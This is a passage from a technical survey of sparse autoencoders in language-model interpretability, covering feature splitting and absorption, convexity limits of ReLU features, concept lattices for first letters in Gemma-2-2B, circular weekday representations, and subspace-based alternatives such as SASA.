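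Nothing in the autoencoder indicates that the six features belong together, and no term in the loss links them. Similar decoder directions would not identify the set either, because features on opposite sides of the ring may well point in opposite directions. Someone has to define the concept as the "or" of these features, usually with the help of labels.

In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". They detect such splits by training a linear classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If the F1 for "starts with L" jumps when they add the second feature, the two features are probably parts of a split. The method needs the label in advance, so it cannot discover an unlabeled concept that is split across several features.

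### Splitting a concept that one feature could capture

If non-convexity caused splitting and absorption, they should not occur when a single half-space separates the concept. Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment is such a case. They built activation vectors in 50 dimensions from four properties, which had mutually perpendicular directions and strength 1 when present. One broad property appeared in 25% of inputs, and three narrow ones each appeared in 5%. When all four appeared independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them perfectly.

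They then changed only where the first narrow property appeared, restricting it to inputs that also had the broad one while keeping it in 5% of all inputs. The broad property's feature stopped firing whenever the narrow property was present. The narrow property's feature fired instead, with a decoder direction that combined both properties.

The combined feature arose because it lowered the L1 penalty. Geometry did not require it, since a flat boundary still separated the inputs with the broad property from all the others. Suppose all decoder directions have length 1 and the directions for the two properties are orthogonal. Two separate features reconstruct an input with both properties using activations of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which lowers the L1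 penalty by about $0.59\lambda$.

The same saving in active features can lead an autoencoder to split independent properties if its dictionary is large enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one per colour and one per shape, with two active on each input. A larger one can use nine, one per combination, with only one active. "Blue" then splits into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", even if a single flat boundary separates blue inputs from all others.

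In the language model, absorption moved information from one feature to another without losing it. The feature for "short" had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so the two features contributed similar amounts along that direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to name the right first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the feature's component along the S direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

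### Which features can coexist in an optimal dictionary

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the same pressure without assuming how the data arose. The theory uses the loss of a ReLU autoencoder but lets the activations take any nonnegative values on each input, as in sparse coding. At a local minimum, no small change to the dictionary and activations can lower the loss, and Dorrell uses this condition to rule out certain pairs of features.

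Let features 1 and 2 have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ and decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Choose a small positive number $\varepsilon$. Lower the first activation by $\varepsilon a_2$ and tilt the second decoder direction towards the first:

$$(a_1-\varepsilon a_2)\,d_1+a_2\,(d_2+\varepsilon d_1)=a_1d_1+a_2d_2 .$$

The reconstruction is unchanged. The first feature's average activation falls by $\varepsilon\bar a_2$, where $\bar a_2$ is the average of $a_2$ over all inputs. The tilted direction is longer than 1 by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the second feature's average activation by $\varepsilon\bar a_2\cos\theta$. The total activation therefore falls by

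$$\varepsilon\,(1-\cos\theta)\,\bar a_2 .$$

This change is available for free only if $a_1-\varepsilon a_2$ never becomes negative. If feature 2 is sometimes active while feature 1 is silent, the first activation needs a constant added on every input to keep it nonnegative. The decoder's offset can cancel the effect on the reconstruction, but the constant adds to the penalty. It must be at least $\varepsilon$ times the largest value that $a_2$ takes while feature 1 is silent. The opposite change, with $\varepsilon$ negative, gives a second restriction. Both features can survive at an optimum only if

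$$\min_{a_1=0}a_2\;\le\;(1-\cos\theta)\,\bar a_2\;\le\;\max_{a_1=0}a_2 ,$$

and if the same holds with the two features exchanged. Dorrell's general condition covers any number of features at once.

Let feature 1 be "dog" and feature 2 be "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is never active when "dog" is inactive, and the right-hand side is zero. The condition fails unless the two directions coincide. If both properties always have strength 1, repeating the change until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1 makes "dog" inactive on labradors and turns the "labrador" decoder direction into the sum of the two original directions. This is the same absorption as in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment.

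Features that are never active together pass much more easily. Splitting replaces "dog" with separate features for each breed. Absorption keeps a feature that looks like "dog" but covers only the dogs without a breed feature. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting in which one piece is a leftover category.

The condition depends on which features are active together, how strongly they fire and the angle between their decoder directions. The concept's convexity is not part of the condition.

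Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of features in an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, tested on the kind of text used for training. The number of pairs makes this support look stronger than it is, because the right-hand side is a maximum over all inputs. One input on which "labrador" fires strongly without "dog" is enough for that pair to satisfy the condition. Pairs can still violate it, as one did on French Wikipedia, where a feature for French loan words was active every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was.

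Convexity can limit how far a ReLU autoencoder absorbs a concept, even when absorption would lower the sparsity penalty. For a "dog" feature to be inactive on labradors but active on other dogs, a flat boundary must separate the two groups. Such a boundary exists in the toy experiment, because subtracting the narrow direction from the broad one gives a score of 1 on the broad property alone and 0 on both together. If the labradors instead lay in the middle of the other dogs, no single ReLU feature could exclude them and keep the rest, because the inputs that activate a ReLU feature form a convex set.

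### Does splitting ever stop?

Dorrell also asks what happens when the dictionary can grow without limit. Suppose an input activates two features. One feature pointing along their combined contribution gives the same reconstruction, and its activation is no larger, because

$$\lVert a_1d_1+a_2d_2\rVert\le a_1+a_2 .$$

With enough features, an optimal dictionary needs only one active feature per input. Two inputs can share a feature if they lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the decoder's offset. Splitting ends once every ray that contains data has its own feature.

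*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* says in its conference abstract that larger autoencoders can stop splitting features, but in its full text that splitting continues indefinitely. Both descriptions are consistent with an end state in which each ray that contains data has its own feature. In a test on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 available features used only four, one for each arm. But activation vectors from a real network rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting could continue until there is close to one feature per vector.

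The sparsity penalty allows splitting to stop a little earlier. With the loss used throughout, a new feature can lower the loss only if some input's reconstruction is off by more than $\lambda/2$, so inputs within that distance of the offset need no feature.

The end state splits convex and non-convex concepts alike. A solid ball to one side of the offset is convex, but it contains points on many rays, so it ends up with many features. A ReLU encoder may be unable to reach this state, because a single half-space cannot always isolate a ray, as in the pentagon of directions.

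In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network builds its activation vectors from a fixed list of atomic features and that each input uses at most $K$ of them. Under further conditions on the data, they prove that a larger dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features. Features from small autoencoders should therefore persist in larger ones. A parent feature that disappears through splitting should return when the dictionary is large enough to hold both the parent and its children.

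The tests used two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Another test measured how well the autoencoders recovered each level of three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and biological species. Recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, the match for a parent concept got worse before it improved as the autoencoders grew.

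Dorrell's loss penalises total activation, so merging "dog" into "labrador" always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead minimise only the reconstruction error and allow each input $K$ active features. If "dog" and "labrador" both fit within that limit, activating both adds no penalty. Whether a parent feature such as "dog" survives may therefore depend on how training limits activation and how strict the limit is. Peng and colleagues stress that the sparsity level has to suit the data.

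Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break into smaller parts. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, using eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. Features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, because they added information it had missed. More similar features usually made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information it already had. Larger autoencoders therefore add new features as well as splitting those found by smaller ones.

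Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first to test whether features break into parts. A feature for "Einstein" broke into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which resembled features in smaller autoencoders. This shows that some features in large dictionaries are compounds. It does not establish that the activation region of "Einstein" is an overlap of the other three regions, because the test concerns what a feature adds to the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

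Peng and colleagues' results do not refute this. Even if 70% of a small dictionary's features persist in larger ones, some of the features the larger ones add can still be compounds.

Another line of work changes the training objective. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to training that treats each input separately, which can lead to different features representing the same concept on different inputs. They add a term that encourages consistent assignments and report that it reduces both problems. The term does not change the network's activation vectors, so an improvement would be hard to explain if the shape of the concepts were the main cause.

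### Separating a child from the rest of its parent

For a child concept $C_1$ inside a parent $C_2$, the earlier pairwise condition for groups reduces to

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C_1)\cap\overline{C_2\setminus C_1}=\varnothing .$$

A group for "labrador" therefore has to exclude all other dogs. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why feature splitting cannot resolve every mixture of concepts.

Much of the difficulty in separating a child concept from the rest of its parent arises because the two touch. If the parent is a single connected solid region, some part of the child must touch the rest of the parent, since otherwise a gap would divide the parent in two. Exact separation therefore fails whatever the child's shape. But if the child is convex, the error can still approach zero, as with other concepts that touch.

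The remaining problem is non-convexity. In the unit disk, the inner disk of radius 0.5 and the ring around it share a boundary, but only the ring has non-members inside its convex hull, so only the ring has an irreducible error.

When two child concepts divide a parent's region between them, both can be convex only if a flat boundary separates them. Leftover categories such as "other dogs" may therefore well be non-convex. A breed in the middle of the dog region can have a convex region, but the remaining dogs surround it, so theirs is not convex. An absorbed parent feature covers such a leftover category, which is another reason to check what the feature excludes before calling it "dog".

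The shape of ReLU regions can also suggest a hierarchy that the labels do not have. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on overlapping two-dimensional clusters with no parent-child relations. For each cluster, they found the region where all the features that covered it were active. The regions for inner clusters contained 92 to 95% of the neighbouring cluster farther out, but the regions for outer clusters contained only 70 to 73% of the neighbour farther in. A half-space has no outer limit, so one that contains an inner cluster easily extends over the clusters farther out. Nesting between two regions therefore does not establish that one concept is a kind of the other.

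### Concept lattices

To compare human hierarchies with those in a trained autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues use concept lattices, a tool from a field called formal concept analysis. A lattice arranges all the sets of inputs that groups of features can pick out, from the broadest to the most specific. Consider two features and four words:

| Word | Feature A: starts with "s" | Feature B: contains "st" |
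|---|---|---|
| stone | active | active |
| sun | active | silent |
| forest | silent | active |
| moon | silent | silent |

The lattice has four nodes, and moving down it adds required features and removes words. The top node contains all four words and requires no features. Below it are {stone, sun}, which requires A, and {stone, forest}, which requires B. These two nodes are incomparable because neither set contains the other. The bottom node, {stone}, requires both features.

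In an exact lattice, the node for a human concept is the overlap of all features active on every example of the concept. Real features miss a few examples, so Zhang and colleagues also consider features active on at least 70% of a concept's examples. But the overlap of all such features often excludes much of the concept. For first letters, it contained less than 70% of the letter's examples in 99% of cases with ReLU and 84% with Top-K. Zhang and colleagues therefore usually take a single feature as the node. Among the features that meet the 70% threshold, they choose the one active on the fewest inputs overall.

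### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, half of them ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Starting letters form an exact hierarchy, because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

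Only 5% of the letter nodes matched their letters. A match required the feature to cover at least 70% of the tokens that start with the letter, and at least 70% of the feature's tokens to start with it. Slightly more than half of the nodes covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but were typically 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". These features seem to respond to a letter anywhere near the start of a token. Choosing the feature with the best F1 for each letter also gave matches in only 5% of cases.

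The convexity limit does not explain this mismatch. Linear classifiers trained on the same activation vectors predicted the first letter of new tokens with 95.8% accuracy, so this layer has regions with flat boundaries that fit the letters well. The trained features did not match those regions.

The study also measured splitting directly. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the region covered by its features in the smallest dictionary. They counted a feature in a larger dictionary as a piece if at least half of its tokens fell inside that region. The table gives the results for dictionaries with about 65,000 features.

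| Autoencoder | Median number of pieces | Share of the region covered | Pieces active per covered token | Size of the smallest feature containing 90% of the union, relative to the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, L0 of 40 | 579 | 75% | 1.9 | 11.1 |
| Top-K, L0 of 160 | 1,922 | 74% | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Top-K, L0 of 640 | 39,400 | 97% | 511 | 0.9 |
| ReLU, L0 of 187 | 117 | 60% | 1.6 | 5.0 |

In three of the four dictionaries, splitting can roughly be described as a union of pieces with little overlap, although the pieces miss a quarter or more of the original region. No single feature in these three represents the whole region, as the last column shows, and the closest is about five to eleven times too large. At an L0 of 640, more than half of the dictionary counts as pieces of a typical letter, so splitting has little meaning there.

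If linear classifiers can identify a letter well, its geometry does not require splitting it into hundreds of pieces. The result fits the sparsity account better, although none of these studies ran the most direct test, which would vary a concept's shape while keeping its frequency and the penalty fixed.

Nested concepts fared even worse than single letters. The study used 1,614 nested pairs, such as "st" within "s" or weekdays within words about time, and looked for each pair in all 36 autoencoders. Of the resulting 58,104 cases, only 0.8% had a separate node for the child inside the node for the parent:

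| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Child's node inside the parent's node | 0.8% |
| Same node for both | 39% |
| Neither node inside the other | 29% |
| No usable node for the parent | 30% |

The autoencoders did not reverse or scatter all the pairs outside the 0.8%. When parent and child share a node, the containment is preserved, but the distinction between them is lost. When the parent had a node, that node contained most of the child's tokens in 78 to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair.

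More surprisingly, neither node contained the other for 27% of two-letter prefixes, compared with only 1.4% of random sets of the same size drawn from the same letters. For example, the human hierarchy places "tw" only under "t", but the features for both "t" and "w" cover it, because "w" also appears near the start of these tokens. The "w" feature was smaller than the "t" feature, so it was the smallest one covering "tw".

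Zhang and colleagues conclude that meaning explains these failures better than geometry. A child's position along its parent's direction did not predict whether the pair would stay nested. The encoder directions of nested features were also nearly perpendicular. These tests rule out some simple explanations based on directions. However, Zhang and colleagues did not check whether other members of the parent lay inside the child's convex hull.

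The autoencoders also contained their own hierarchies. For example, features for Reuters and CNN fell under a feature for news media. The narrower concept was truly a kind of the broader one in 70% of the pairs tested when the broader feature was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, but in only 3% when it was active on more than 10%. Since 87% of nested features had a parent active on more than 10% of tokens, most nesting in the lattice carries little meaning.

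Conjunctions of features recovered some child concepts that single features missed, such as the set of tokens that start with a given letter and have a leading space. In four of the five autoencoders Zhang and colleagues examined, a conjunction of the letter feature and a feature for leading spaces reached an average F1 between 0.53 and 0.71, while the best single feature reached only 0.31 to 0.47. In the fifth autoencoder, which was the densest, both scored 0.20 or less.

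### When absorption occurs

Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if a linear classifier identified its first letter correctly, no feature for that letter fired, and another feature supplied enough of the letter's direction. The absorption rate, averaged over the letters, was 22 to 32% in the widest Top-K autoencoders with an L0 between 20 and 40. It was at most 2.4% in Top-K autoencoders with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in the ReLU autoencoders.

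The lower absorption rate for ReLU autoencoders is partly misleading. In ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, the best features for a letter fired on only 9 to 70% of its tokens. No other feature took over the remaining tokens, so they did not count as absorbed. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that the autoencoder never learned a general feature.

Allowing more active features reduces absorption but can make the general feature too broad. In the widest Top-K autoencoders, when a child feature fired, the parent feature also fired 41% of the time at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. At 640, however, the feature chosen for one letter was active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters.

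In Top-K autoencoders, competition causes most of these misses. With $k=20$, the parent's score was positive on 85 to 96% of the tokens where only a child fired, but other features outranked it. A ReLU feature with the same scores would have been active. Top-K can therefore turn off a parent in the middle of its own region without a flat boundary around the child. This may contribute to Top-K's higher absorption rates, but the autoencoders compared were trained separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect.

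The Gemma results also show that an absorbing feature need not be a child of the feature it absorbs. In one Top-K autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with the letter. Another feature absorbed 306 of them, including "stal" and "stasis". That feature responded to "st" anywhere in a token, so it also fired on "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fired on started with "s". The two features resemble A and B in the small lattice, where neither contains the other.

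Among 7,067 absorbing features, Zhang and colleagues found none that fired only on tokens where its parent feature also fired. In 99.99% of cases, neither feature's tokens included all of the other's. This result follows partly from the definition of absorption, which requires that the parent not fire where the absorbing feature does. Even a feature that fired only on "short" would fail the test if the parent feature for words starting with S never fired on that word. About half of the absorbing features' tokens did not start with the parent's letter, which is stronger evidence that many cases of absorption involve two overlapping concepts rather than a strict hierarchy. Dorrell's argument for strict hierarchies does not directly cover such pairs, although a tight limit on the number of active features can still force a choice between them.

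## Concepts laid out on curves and surfaces

Concepts such as temperature, age and colour take a range of values, unlike a yes-or-no concept such as whether a word starts with "s". Networks often represent these values along a curve or surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. The best-known example is the days of the week, which form a circle in calendar order.

### What features can do on a circle

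If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A ReLU feature whose encoder direction has length 1 and points at Wednesday has a score of $\cos\varphi+b$ at an angle $\varphi$ from Wednesday, where $b$ is the bias. With a bias of −0.8, the feature is active within 37 degrees of Wednesday, which includes no other day. With a bias of zero, it is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The direction and bias can be chosen so that a feature is active on any given arc shorter than the full circle and inactive on the rest. Convexity therefore does not prevent an autoencoder from having one feature per day.

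When the days of the week lie on a circle, a conjunction of features can separate any set of days from the others, because no point on a circle lies in the convex hull of other points on it. "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" takes three features, which exclude Tuesday, Thursday and the weekend respectively. But no conjunction can separate the whole circle from other inputs near its centre, and the same is true of any ring.

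The real arrangement of the days may avoid this problem. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the radius of the circle varies with another dimension, a kind of intensity, so the full shape resembles a cone. If inputs that do not mention a day lie at the tip of the cone, one feature pointing along its axis can separate all seven days from them.

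The harder problem is that no single feature represents the day as a variable. With zero bias, the Wednesday feature activates equally on Tuesday and Thursday, and not at all on the other four days. Any linear score that varies around the circle takes each value between its lowest and highest at two points, so at least two scores are needed to determine a position.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues define when a multidimensional representation is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for dog breeds. A circle is irreducible by this definition. Because real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, Engels and colleagues score how close a representation comes.

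One way to find irreducible representations is to cluster an autoencoder's decoder directions by cosine similarity, then reconstruct activation vectors from one cluster at a time and look at the resulting shape. This should work because an autoencoder trained with a sparsity penalty is expected to cover a circle with many narrow features, and neighbouring features should have similar directions.

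In GPT-2, this method found circles for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century. Their clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Few other clusters were interpretable, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

They then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether the models use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, even though it has the circles, so a circle alone is not evidence that a model can calculate with it.

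The intervention used a fitted plane in which the starting days form a circle. It moved the activation vector to another day's position in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

The plane found by clustering autoencoder features worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.01 on average with the autoencoder's plane and by 2.58 with the fitted plane. When both planes were reused at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. Clustering the features had therefore recovered a plane that the model uses, although no single feature represents the day by itself.

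### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's position towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. This suggests that points between the days represent times. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but disputed this interpretation. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

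The model also did not use the shift when predicting a time. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Even when a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation vector moved towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than into the arc between the days. Gupta and colleagues also moved vectors around the circle in layer 2 at constant speed. Activations in later layers changed little when the vector was near a day and quickly when it was between days, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states. This result is weaker evidence, because low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where a network's activation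 vectors normally lie.

If the days of the week are seven separate states, an autoencoder with one feature per day describes them completely, but context makes those features harder to learn. In web text, vectors for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. A feature that uses only the circle's plane would therefore often confuse neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from shifts that moved all seven days together, so an accurate feature would have to correct for context using other directions.

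Weekdays are discrete, so these results may not extend to continuous concepts such as temperature and colour. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for both in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved vectors between neighbouring values, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly. But Gupta and colleagues found that such changes look smoother when the intervention is closer to the output, so smoothness alone is weak evidence that the intermediate points mean anything.

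### Capturing a curve or tiling it

Bhalla and colleagues define what it would mean for an autoencoder to capture a manifold $M$. Suppose $M$ lies in a flat subspace with $k$ dimensions, so that $k=2$ for a circle. The autoencoder captures $M$ to precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ features satisfies

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S}a_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }M,$$

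with any fixed offset already subtracted. The same few features must reconstruct the whole shape. The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different parts of it.

For a ReLU autoencoder, $k$ features are often too few. The cone of two decoder directions is only a wedge, so two features cannot reconstruct a circle around the offset. Three can. Let their decoder directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, with activations

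$$a_i=\tfrac23\,(1+d_i\cdot x).$$

None of these is negative on a circle of radius 1. The three directions sum to zero, so the constant parts cancel in the reconstruction and the remaining terms add up to exactly $x$.

Capture of this kind has a high L1 penalty:

| Features covering the circle | Active at a typical point | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Three, 120 degrees apart | 3 | 2 |
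| Four, along both axes in both directions | 2 | 1.27 |
| Many narrow ones | a few neighbours | close to 1 |

The first two dictionaries reconstruct the circle exactly, and the third can approximate it as closely as required. The penalty therefore favours many narrow features even though three or four are enough.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary has $d$ perpendicular directions that span it. If $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt d$, adding any other direction in that subspace lowers the best achievable loss.

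To see why, take the point (0.8, 0.6) with $\lambda=0.1$. Dalili and Mahdavi halve the squared error in the loss, so the best activations along the two axes are 0.7 and 0.5, each 0.1 below the point's coordinate. The remaining error is (0.1, 0.1). A new direction halfway between the axes has a dot product of 0.14 with this error. Because this exceeds $\lambda$, a small activation along the new direction reduces the squared-error term by more than it adds to the penalty.

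The theorem assumes sparse coding that allows negative activations. It describes which solutions have lower loss, not what a ReLU encoder will learn, and it does not cover Top-K.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a positive result for an idealised encoder, under three conditions:

- some group of $k$ features spans the manifold's subspace;
- the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold accurately;
- the absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$.

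The error from using the group alone is then at most a constant times the original reconstruction error. The third condition makes features outside the group poor substitutes for those inside it, so an accurate code can put little activation on the outside features.

That condition also excludes tiling from the start, because for a circle it requires every pair of directions to be more than 70 degrees apart, and neighbouring tiles are much closer than that. The proof also uses an encoder related to matching pursuit instead of the trained encoder. The theorem therefore identifies dictionaries that would capture a manifold but does not show that training will produce one.

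Encoders that represent concepts as prototypes, such as SpaDE, have a different difficulty when an activation vector combines points from two manifolds, such as a day and a month. Prototypes close to the data must then represent combinations, so seven days and twelve months would take 84 prototypes. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such prototypes cannot lie close to the day circle if the month's contribution is perpendicular to the day's and never shorter than some minimum length.

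### What trained autoencoders did

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data built from 48 known manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was a sum of points from four of the manifolds. They trained Top-K autoencoders with 512 features and measured how much of each manifold's variance a group of about $k_M$ features could explain, where $k_M$ is the dimension of the manifold's subspace.

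The score was highest when about four features were active per input. Unrelated manifolds shared features when fewer were active, and redundant features covered each manifold when many more were. But representing four of these manifolds together takes about ten coordinates on average, so four active features cannot capture most combinations in the strict sense. The peak is better understood as the best compromise among the settings tested.

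Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. On average, a small group of features did not capture the manifolds. The explained variance kept rising as they added features and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the dimension of the subspace. Some excess is unavoidable, because nonnegative activations need more than $k$ features to represent a shape that surrounds the offset. The researchers call the observed pattern dilution, meaning that many overlapping features cover each region and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold.

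Individual features responded to limited sets of values, which were not always contiguous. Some features for calendar years responded to a particular final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Years ending in 3 are scattered along a timeline but can still occupy a convex region of the network's activation space. On a helix with one turn per decade, these years lie above one another on the same side, so one half-space can select them all.

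Features from different autoencoders matched poorly, but the overall layout of a given manifold was very similar across them. This suggests that some disagreement between training runs comes from dividing the same shape in different ways.

The remaining task is to find which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for this, using the three best features for each of three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering, did not separate the three groups. Features that tile a circle, like those that covered the ring, need not point in similar directions, and features that jointly capture a subspace may be perpendicular.

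Measures of which features fire together worked better. One of the two best was the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly two features promote or suppress each other after accounting for all the others. It recovered known manifolds without labels and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But the test covered only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping features this way unreliable when features respond to several things.

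### How many directions tiling takes

Dalili and Mahdavi also give a lower bound on the number of decoder directions. Suppose a concept occupies a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and at most $k<d$ directions may be active at once. To reconstruct every point to within a small distance $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must satisfy

$$N\ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

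where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch.

The exponent comes from comparing areas. There are at most about $N^k$ ways to choose $k$ directions from $N$. The points within $\varepsilon$ of the flat space spanned by one choice take up a share of the sphere proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. To cover the patch, the number of choices times this share must exceed a fixed amount, which gives the bound.

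Representing a full circle of radius 1 with one active feature at a time and an error of at most 0.1 takes exactly 32 ReLU features. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from a feature's direction is $\sin\varphi$ away from the line along it, so the error limit allows an angle of 5.7 degrees on either side, an arc of 11.5 degrees. A ReLU feature covers only one such arc because its activation cannot be negative. Dalili and Mahdavi's bound allows negative activations, so each direction also covers the opposite arc and 16 directions are enough.

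Halving the allowed error doubles both numbers. In more dimensions, the growth depends strongly on how many directions can be active:

| Dimension of the subspace | Growth in the bound when the error halves, one active | Two active | Three active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | none | none |
| 3 | 4 times | 1.4 times | none |
| 5 | 16 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

Once $k$ reaches $d$, a set of $d$ perpendicular directions reconstructs everything exactly if negative activations are allowed.

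The dimension in the bound is the dimension of the subspace, and the bound applies only if the concept fills a patch of the sphere in that subspace. The days of the week don't fill a patch if they are seven isolated points, and seven directions reconstruct them exactly. A thin curve that winds through five dimensions also doesn't fill a patch, so with one active direction, the number of directions it needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, not $1/\varepsilon^4$.

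In a synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi varied how many features a Top-K autoencoder could activate per input, then counted the features that together contributed most of the activity in a known subspace. With 64 active features per input, the autoencoder used about 32 features for a 16-dimensional subspace, or two per dimension. With 32 active, it used 647, and reconstruction got worse. For a four-dimensional subspace, it used about eight in both cases.

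### Subspaces as features

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, replaces each direction with a group of directions that switch on together. The encoder computes a vector for each group and keeps the groups with the longest vectors. A penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution under this objective uses one group for the entire concept, provided the group is large enough and the penalty is small enough. They have not proved this for several concepts at once.

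This selection rule also avoids the convexity limit. Suppose a group's vector is the position in the plane of a circle of radius 1, measured from its centre, and the group is active when that vector is longer than 0.5. The group is then active everywhere on the circle and inactive at the centre, and the vector's coordinates give the position on the circle.

The main comparison used GPT-2 Small, with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 active groups. Ordinary autoencoders had the same total of 24,576 directions, with 120 active. The table gives the best result among the Top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka types.

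| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First letters fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for automated descriptions of features | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families included weekdays, months and colours. A linear classifier used either one SASA group or up to six ordinary features to tell the members of a family apart. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group and the features by how well they detected the family as a whole. This may disadvantage the ordinary autoencoders, because the six features that best detect weekdays in general might not be the six that best distinguish Monday from Tuesday. The absorption score for families also treats a whole SASA group as one unit.

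Group size seems to matter. With two directions per group instead of six, average absorption in the families rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary autoencoder. The lower description score is a real drawback, since broad groups, such as one that covered days, months, years and seasons, are harder to summarise in a sentence.

Interventions on Mistral 7B suggest that the groups affect the model's output. In prompts where the next word was likely to be a month, removing the part of the activation vector in the month group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised that probability from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

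### Can one manifold use up a dictionary?

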